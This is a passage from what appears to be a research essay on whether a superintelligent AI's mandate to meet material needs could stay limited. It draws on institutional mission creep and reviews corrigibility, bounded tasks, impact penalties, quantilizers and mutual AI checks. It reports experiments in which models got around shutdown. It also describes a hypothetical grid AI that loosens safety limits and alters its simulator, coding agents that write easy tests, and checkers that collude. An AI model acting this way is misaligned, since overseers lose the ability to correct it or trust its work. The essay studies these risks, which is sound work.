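Spending after the Second World War does not fit this well. US federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but fell back to about 11% by 1948. Higgs thought spending was too narrow a measure, because a government can keep new powers and public support for using them even when its budget shrinks. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. But crises can't explain all the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest welfare states.

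An emergency power can also spread to other uses before the emergency ends. Singapore told people that its Covid-19 app, TraceTogether, would use their data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, which most users had not known. After public pressure, Parliament limited police access to investigations of serious crimes such as murder. The government retired the app after the pandemic.

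An AI's emergency powers might be harder to withdraw because they would probably work better. Suppose a provider stopped a pandemic in three weeks by tracking everyone's movements and closing roads. Voters would have to give up a system that had just saved many of their lives, without knowing when the next outbreak would come.

### What happened at the World Bank and the IMF

An institution can expand beyond its written mandate, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did. It was founded in 1944 to promote stable exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency. Its founding articles did not provide for conditions on its loans, but it began attaching them in the 1950s, and its members made the practice legal only in 1969, according to Babb and Buira's *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (2004).

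Peru's first loan agreement with the IMF, in 1954, was two pages long and set no explicit targets. Its 1993 agreement ran to thirteen pages and covered privatisation, trade and labour law. The average IMF programme had 2 formal conditions requiring changes to a country's economic institutions in 1987, 16 in 1997 and 12 in 1999. During the Asian financial crisis, policy commitments of this kind reached 94 in South Korea and 140 in Indonesia.

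The IMF could cite its founding articles to justify this expansion, since they include high employment and real income among its aims. Joseph Gold, who had long run its legal department, objected that such aims did not give the IMF "jurisdiction over economic growth". An AI's mandate to meet material needs could cause a similar dispute, because nearly everything a government does affects whether people have food and homes.

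Babb and Buira attribute the most recent expansion mainly to the US Treasury, the IMF's most powerful backer, and call it "mission push" rather than mission creep. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, supports part of this view with evidence from 630,500 job advertisements posted by 234 international bodies between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements show what staff were doing, which may differ from the official mandate. Liu looked at the periods after the Paris climate process and the release of ChatGPT, and compared organisations whose most important member state made climate or AI a priority with those whose most important member state did not.

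Organisations moved into climate or AI work only when their main backer cared about it, and they moved out again when that backer lost interest. US-dominated organisations, for example, did less climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Interviews with 14 staff members suggested that senior officials usually started the new work without direct orders from a government, hoping to attract money and attention.

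*Global Governance Unbound?* (2024) gives staff and leaders a larger role in expansion, and predicts that expansion will be hard to reverse because the officials and countries that benefit from new work will defend it. Its analysis of 3,571 IMF research papers from 2004 to 2018 found a moderate shift towards subjects such as climate and gender equality and away from the IMF's core work. This doesn't directly conflict with Liu's study, which examined job advertisements rather than research topics. But Liu's evidence shows that at least some growth can be reversed if a powerful backer wants it to be.

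The World Bank's mandate grew even though its founding articles forbid it to interfere in its members' politics and tell it to consider only economic matters. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that it could still work on how countries were governed where this affected their economies. By the late 1990s the Bank was campaigning against corruption. In Foreign Affairs (2001), its former managing director Jessica Einhorn complained of "mission creep". An article reposted by Global Policy Forum quotes her view that the mission had become so complex that it "strains credulity" to call the Bank manageable.

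Whoever runs an AI will probably care about careers or budgets, even if the AI does not. A company that charges for use would earn more if its food service also advised people on their marriages. A government could use the same system to find out which districts were unhappy with its rule. The IMF's history suggests that these interests might expand a mandate even if the AI never sought more power.

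### Why some bodies stay narrow

Other international bodies have changed much less. Governments founded the Universal Postal Union in 1874, and it still mainly sets the rules for sending mail between countries, though it has added services such as money transfers. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875 to look after the metre and the kilogram, now also covers time and electricity, but its work is still measurement. But standards bodies can also move beyond their original purpose. The International Organization for Standardization began in 1947 with industrial standards, and in 2010 it published guidance on social responsibility.

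The postal union stayed narrow partly because its task is easy to define. People can agree on whether a letter has arrived, while "development" can include almost anything. The union also has little to offer in exchange for obedience on other matters. It sets rules, but national postal services deliver the letters, so it can't hold back a country's mail until that country passes a new labour law. The IMF has more leverage because it lends to governments that may have no other lender.

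Few powerful people want a postal union to do more. Liu found that international bodies generally kept to their original work when their main backer was indifferent to a new issue. *Global Governance Unbound?* also notes that some organisations limit themselves to a narrow area of work to avoid damaging competition with others.

An AI that guaranteed everyone's material needs would be much more like the World Bank and the IMF than the postal union. Its goal would be broad, people would depend on what it supplied, and governments would have strong reasons to want influence over it. A narrower system that only forecast harvests or set water standards would be more like the postal union, but it would not guarantee that anyone's needs were met.

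### An illustration over a century

Even a small yearly chance that the mandate grows adds up. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of extending it each year, and no one can reverse an extension. The chance that the mandate is still unchanged after 100 years is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The 2% is invented, since nobody has measured the rate for an AI, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

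| Assumption | Chance that the mandate has its original scope after 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of a permanent extension each year | 13% |
| 1% chance of a permanent extension each year | 37% |
| 2% at first, halving every 20 years as the limit becomes a tradition | 46% |
| Either no risk or a 4% risk each year, with equal probability | 51% |
| 2% chance of an extension each year, and a 5% chance of repealing it in each later year | 71% |

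The result depends most on whether people can reverse an extension, and less on when the risk occurs. If the risk came only from a crisis once a decade, with a 20% chance of an extension each time, the chance of no change would be about 11%, close to the original 13%.

The calculation also counts every extension equally, whether it adds dental care to the list or lets the AI choose the government. A mandate could therefore fail this test within a few years and still leave people in charge of nearly everything that matters to them.

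### Drift towards neglect

A mandate can also shrink. In 1996, the US Congress replaced the cash entitlement for poor families with grants to states of about $16.5 billion a year. It did not tie the grants to inflation, so they now buy far less than they did then, and Congress never had to vote for most of that cut. An AI's owners could similarly leave a food allowance unchanged while prices rose, or gradually accept smaller rooms as "shelter".

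Officials can also reduce their obligations by changing who qualifies. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee affects what happens to thousands of people, who often have no say in whether they are sent home. An AI that had to feed every "resident" would not have to feed someone whom a government had reclassified as a visitor.

A growing mandate can also lead to neglect of the original work. The IMF's staff had limited time, so its newer research subjects took attention away from its core work. A superintelligence would have much more capacity, but its owners might still put their best engineers on whichever services earned the most.

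An AI could also neglect people because of how its builders wrote its goal. One commenter on Armstrong's essay considers a satisficer that must never let its expected success fall below the target. Such an AI would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the target, since its estimate could never fall without new information. An AI that had to keep its own estimate of hunger low could therefore meet its goal by no longer checking whether anyone was hungry.

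### Growth that people choose

People might extend the mandate openly, after a long debate and a fair vote. That would be hard to call a failure, because a limit that leaves politics to people should presumably let them change it. The British Post Office was set up to carry mail but began paying state pensions in 1909, and few Britons now think it should have refused. If a country found that AI companions comforted people with dementia and voted to provide them, holding it to an older list of needs would put the judgement of those who wrote the list above that of the people living under it.

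As with one person's request for help, a vote would be less reassuring if the AI had shaped what people wanted or if they feared losing their food. It would also matter whether the people who lost the vote could refuse the new service. A majority could more easily justify choosing an AI teacher for its own children than imposing one on the children of a religious minority.

A series of free choices can also produce a result that most voters would have rejected if offered it all at once. They might let the AI run the schools in one decade, the courts in the next and the police in the one after, each time for good reasons. Later voters would know less about the alternative. Parents who had never met a human teacher could freely vote to keep the AI in charge of their schools, with little experience to help them judge what they were giving up.

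## What could keep the mandate limited?

Laws could limit an AI to meeting material needs, but only if someone can notice when it oversteps and make it stop. Engineers could instead build restraint into the AI, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably for a system more capable than its builders. A sensible plan would probably use both laws and built-in restraint.

### Six tests for a bounded superintelligence

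Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether institutions could keep a superintelligence within bounds. The arrangement in question meets five conditions:

- An AI far more capable than any person or institution holds a defined role in government.
- A constitution limits it to a named field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
- National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
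- Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
- People must renew the arrangement at regular intervals.

An AI with a mandate for basic provision could meet all five. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the problems below would arise even with a well-meaning system.

Rost applies six tests, drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them.

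| Test | What it asks | Result for a bounded superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Fails for now; better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Fails for now; better technology might help |
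| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails; better design might help |

Rost calls four of these failures (legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience) structural because they would persist however engineers built the system. Two of them still seem open to better design, since courts could enforce the mandate's limits and several AIs could replace a single one whose breakdown would be a disaster.

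Legitimacy is harder. Rost takes from the philosopher John Rawls the view that political power is legitimate only if citizens can understand and accept the reasons for using it. Sometimes they can't because the reasoning is hidden, as with COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending whose maker kept its workings secret. Researchers may learn to expose an AI's hidden reasoning, but people might see every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still be unable to follow it. Non-domination raises a similar difficulty, since nobody has worked out what it would mean for people to control something that can outthink them on every subject.

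Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. Providing food may be an easier case than most, because people can tell whether there is bread in the shops more easily than whether an AI has prevented a war. But they could not tell from full shops whether the AI had read everyone's messages to keep them stocked.

An obvious objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow what their rulers do, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. Rost's better reply is that even someone who judges governments purely by results needs a way to measure those results without relying on the AI.

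### Why the checks fail together

A central bank publishes its minutes, answers questions from legislators and has leaders who serve fixed terms. Legislators who can't follow its economic models can still see that prices have doubled and refuse to reappoint the governor. If one of these checks fails, the others may still work.

Suppose each of the three checks misses 30% of abuses. If they fail independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of abuses get past all three. But if each check depends on the same officials understanding what an AI is doing, one misunderstanding can defeat all three, and as many as 30% may get through. Rost argues that this would happen with a superintelligence. Explanations, hearings and penalties all require someone who can judge its work, so adding more committees of the same kind would not help much.

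### Dictators and central bankers

The Roman Republic sometimes gave one man, called a dictator, nearly all the powers of the state to deal with a single problem, such as an invasion. Custom required him to resign as soon as he had finished. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost describes a strict six-month limit, though surviving records suggest the Romans did not always apply one. The limit on the dictator's task was at least as important. A dictator appointed to hold elections could not take command of an army against the Senate's wishes.

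Rost attributes the dictatorship's success to the dictator having only a modest advantage over other Romans, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. After 202 BC the office fell out of use for about 120 years. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war, and used it to remake the constitution. Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC and again for about a year, then received a ten-year term, and in 44 BC became dictator for life. The limits had worked while other people could enforce them. Whatever its intentions, an AI that ran a country's farms and hospitals would have more power over the public than Caesar did.

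Central banks have narrow legal mandates, but their activities have expanded. The European Central Bank (ECB) must above all keep prices stable, and the US Federal Reserve must pursue both stable prices and high employment. Those goals stayed the same after the 2008 financial crisis, but the methods changed greatly. The Federal Reserve's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in 2007 to nearly $9 trillion in 2022, mainly because it bought government debt and mortgage securities. Legislators also gave the ECB and the Bank of England the job of supervising banks.

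In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because it had not shown that its bond purchases were proportionate to their side effects. The EU's highest court had already approved the programme. The ECB supplied some documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. Limiting an institution's purposes may therefore do little to limit its methods, especially in an emergency. An AI's mandate would need to list forbidden methods, such as reading private messages or handling ballots, as well as permitted purposes.

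### The lowest level that can do the job

Subsidiarity is the rule that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them. In fields where the EU shares power with its member states, its treaties let it act only if the states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU could do it better.

National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. If the objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission, which drafts the laws, receives a "yellow card" and must review the draft, but may keep it unchanged. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts only three yellow cards since 2009:

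- In 2012, the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike. Rost notes that it gave a lack of support among national governments as its reason, not the parliaments' objections.
- In 2013, parliaments objected to a European public prosecutor, and 20 countries eventually went ahead without the rest.
- Later, parliaments in 11 countries objected to new rules on workers sent abroad, with no effect.

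The European Parliament found little evidence that national parliaments' objections lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly. Committees of those parliaments have asked for a lower "yellow card" threshold, but the Commission opposes this, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

An AI could show that it would do almost any job better, so only the other half of the treaty's rule, that people can't do the job well enough themselves, would restrain it. A school board that teaches children well enough would keep its schools, even if the AI would teach the children better. Rost defends this by arguing that running their own affairs has value for people apart from the results. But someone other than the AI would have to decide what counts as "well enough", and the decision would have to be binding, unlike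 a yellow card.

Rost suggests remedies for three of the pressures that make a mandate grow. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow legislatures that keep handing over new fields. Emergency rules written in advance would limit what the AI could do in a crisis, and an independent body would set the boundaries between overlapping fields. All three remedies depend on people being willing to refuse an AI that is probably right.

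### Corrigibility

Engineers could make the AI itself accept limits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the original definition of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

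One way to achieve part of this is to make the AI unsure what people want. In an example with invented numbers, an AI has a plan that is 60% likely to be worth +10 to people and 40% likely to be worth −10.

- If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it lets people decide and they always judge correctly, they allow only the good plan, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

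The AI therefore does best by letting people decide. But if they judge correctly only half the time, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, and the AI would do better to ignore them. A superintelligence might often have good reason to trust its own judgement over theirs.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this approach also requires an AI that already tries to serve people, which is itself a difficult problem, and offers a method meant to work with any goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result showing that even an AI with the right goals may resist shutdown if it knows things people don't.

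Experiments on real models are less alarming than they first seem. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such tests reveal little about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. They also reveal little about whether an AI responsible for feeding a country would resist if it expected people to go hungry without it.

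Training an AI to accept shutdown can make it less useful. One recent method teaches an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad describes a small game in which such an agent can stop after two moves or press a button to get three more moves and collect more coins. The agent chooses between the two at random, no matter how many coins it gives up by stopping early. An AI trained this way to provide food might not resist being switched off, but it might also fail to keep its own power on.

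Even perfect corrigibility would not keep a mandate limited. A minister who can correct the AI may also be able to order it to report on the opposition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. Nobody yet knows how to build an agent that defers to the right people but refuses to help them abuse their authority.

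### Bounded tasks and separate services

People could also give an AI only jobs with a clear end and fixed resources, such as planning this season's planting in one district with a given budget. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours this "bounded autonomy" and argues that little would be lost, because tasks such as finding new cures need expertise more than independence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) would have AI only give advice by default. Any power to act would require explicit approval, a limit on how fast the AI could act, and a log of its actions.

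The mandate is hard to keep limited because feeding a country never ends. Somebody has to coordinate thousands of small jobs, and officials who approve hundreds of plans a day will soon stop reading them.

Training can also limit how far ahead an AI plans. Ordinary training may teach a coding agent to write easy tests so that its code will pass them later. *MONA* (2025) rewards each step separately, using an overseer's opinion of whether the step is sensible, so the agent gains nothing later from writing an easy test. According to DeepMind's report, this method has worked in language-model agents. But the AI might drop a good plan because the overseer couldn't see its benefits.

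*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends the idea of bounded tasks to AI as a whole. Many specialised services would replace the single superintelligent agent, and some would develop new services. One might forecast harvests and another design drugs, so no single system would hold the whole mandate. Drexler argues that a service can use broad knowledge of the world and still perform only a narrow task, as a translation program does.

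Drexler also warns that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, strengthen people with bad intentions, or produce addictive applications. The plan depends on developers choosing services over general agents, but companies now sell general-purpose models that act as agents. If one AI coordinated all the services, it would hold much of the power that the plan was supposed to divide.

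### Penalties for side effects

Designers could penalise an AI for changing the world more than its job requires. One method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals and measures how much each action would change its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain the formula, which is roughly:

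score = reward − λ × total change in ability to achieve the extra goals

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose opening a canteen earns a reward of 10 and changes the AI's abilities by 2, while seizing a port earns 12 and changes them by 9, because whoever controls a port can do many other things.

| λ | Canteen | Port | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 0 | Seize the port |
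| 0.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | Open the canteen |
| 6 | −2 | −42 | 0 | Do nothing, and people go hungry |

The original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati adjust it automatically, raising it after a harmful result and lowering it slightly after a safe one. They also replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. In software tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims, and the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. However, the guarantee covers only the average over many actions, which is suitable for software errors but not for a coup, since even one would be unacceptable.

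Earlier versions worked only in simple settings such as grid worlds, which are small games played on a board of squares, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Penalties can also discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents did one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced how often the agents helped, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

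The comparison with doing nothing would become a problem for an AI that provides food. If the AI did nothing in its first year, human farmers would still be at work, but if it did nothing after running the farms for twenty years, there would be a famine.

### Mild optimisation

An AI could also pursue its goal less intensely. A quantilizer, for example, picks a plan at random from those that score highest. If one plan in a million would be disastrous, picking from the top-scoring tenth raises the chance of disaster to at most one in 100,000. An AI that always picks the top-scoring plan might pick a disastrous one every time.

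The top-scoring plan can be disastrous because no score captures everything people care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that manages an electricity grid and loses points for power cuts. Most cuts happen when safety systems shut equipment down, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. A less capable AI could not have done either.

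Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough AI with a fixed goal of this kind causes a catastrophe unless people give it an impractical amount of information about what they want. Their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives the AI no information about the value of others, though a second proof partly relaxes this. They also prove that an AI with some intermediate amount of restraint can produce better results than an AI with no information, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", but the proof does not identify the right amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

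Developers already use mild versions of this idea, for example by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training. But in its report, DeepMind did not expect quantilizers to be worth the loss of performance, and said that most methods of limiting optimisation had not been tried in frontier systems. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested "good enough" thresholds in language models, but left open whether they prevent this kind of failure. The loss of performance might be more acceptable for basic provision than for curing cancer, since a country doesn't need the best possible harvest.

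### AIs that check one another

Rost thinks any workable plan would need several AIs with the power to check each other. As with committees of officials, extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. Even checkers from different companies might miss some of the same breaches, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

The checkers might also collude with the AI they are supposed to watch, like the agents that granted favours at an absent team's expense. Drexler thinks people could easily disrupt such collusion. *Humble Superintelligence* adds that superintelligent AIs might be unable to predict one another, which would make secret deals harder but also make it harder for a checker to predict the provider. A checker able to stop the provider would itself need a lot of power, so somebody would have to limit its mandate too.

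### Expiry dates

Rost's arrangement requires regular renewal, which forces a public decision even when nobody has complained. But renewal can become a habit. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the others until they lapsed in 2020.

An expiry date also works only if the country can manage without renewal. If people would starve without the AI, legislators will renew its authority whatever it has done. It would be better to keep the food guarantee permanent and let the AI's additional powers expire, especially those granted in an emergency. The guarantee could also pass to a different provider at each renewal, if one existed. Regular trials in which people ran part of the system themselves would show whether legislators could still refuse to renew.

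### Can people lift the limit?

A limit that people can vote to lift will probably not last forever, because a capable AI gives them good reasons to lift it. A public procedure could at least slow this down. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule could require two votes to extend an AI's mandate. Each new purpose would need its own votes, so that a bill about dental care could not also give the AI a role in the courts. The AI could answer factual questions but not propose extensions or campaign for them. Removing an added power could take only one vote, so that a mistaken extension would be easier to reverse.

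A limit that nobody can lift would need an enforcer stronger than the public, and in practice that would be the AI. It would have to refuse a lawful order from an elected government because an earlier generation had forbidden it. The night watchman would similarly resist any change that lacked a consensus of the major powers. Such an AI would not be fully corrigible, and it would make the final decision on a political question, which the limited mandate was supposed to leave to people.

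Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, but it may not abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. An AI's mandate could similarly be mostly amendable, with a small permanent core that bars the AI from choosing officials, counting votes or blocking its own shutdown. Those bans would take a few choices away from later voters to protect their power to make the rest. A permanent list of material needs has no such justification, since later voters may reasonably disagree about what people need.
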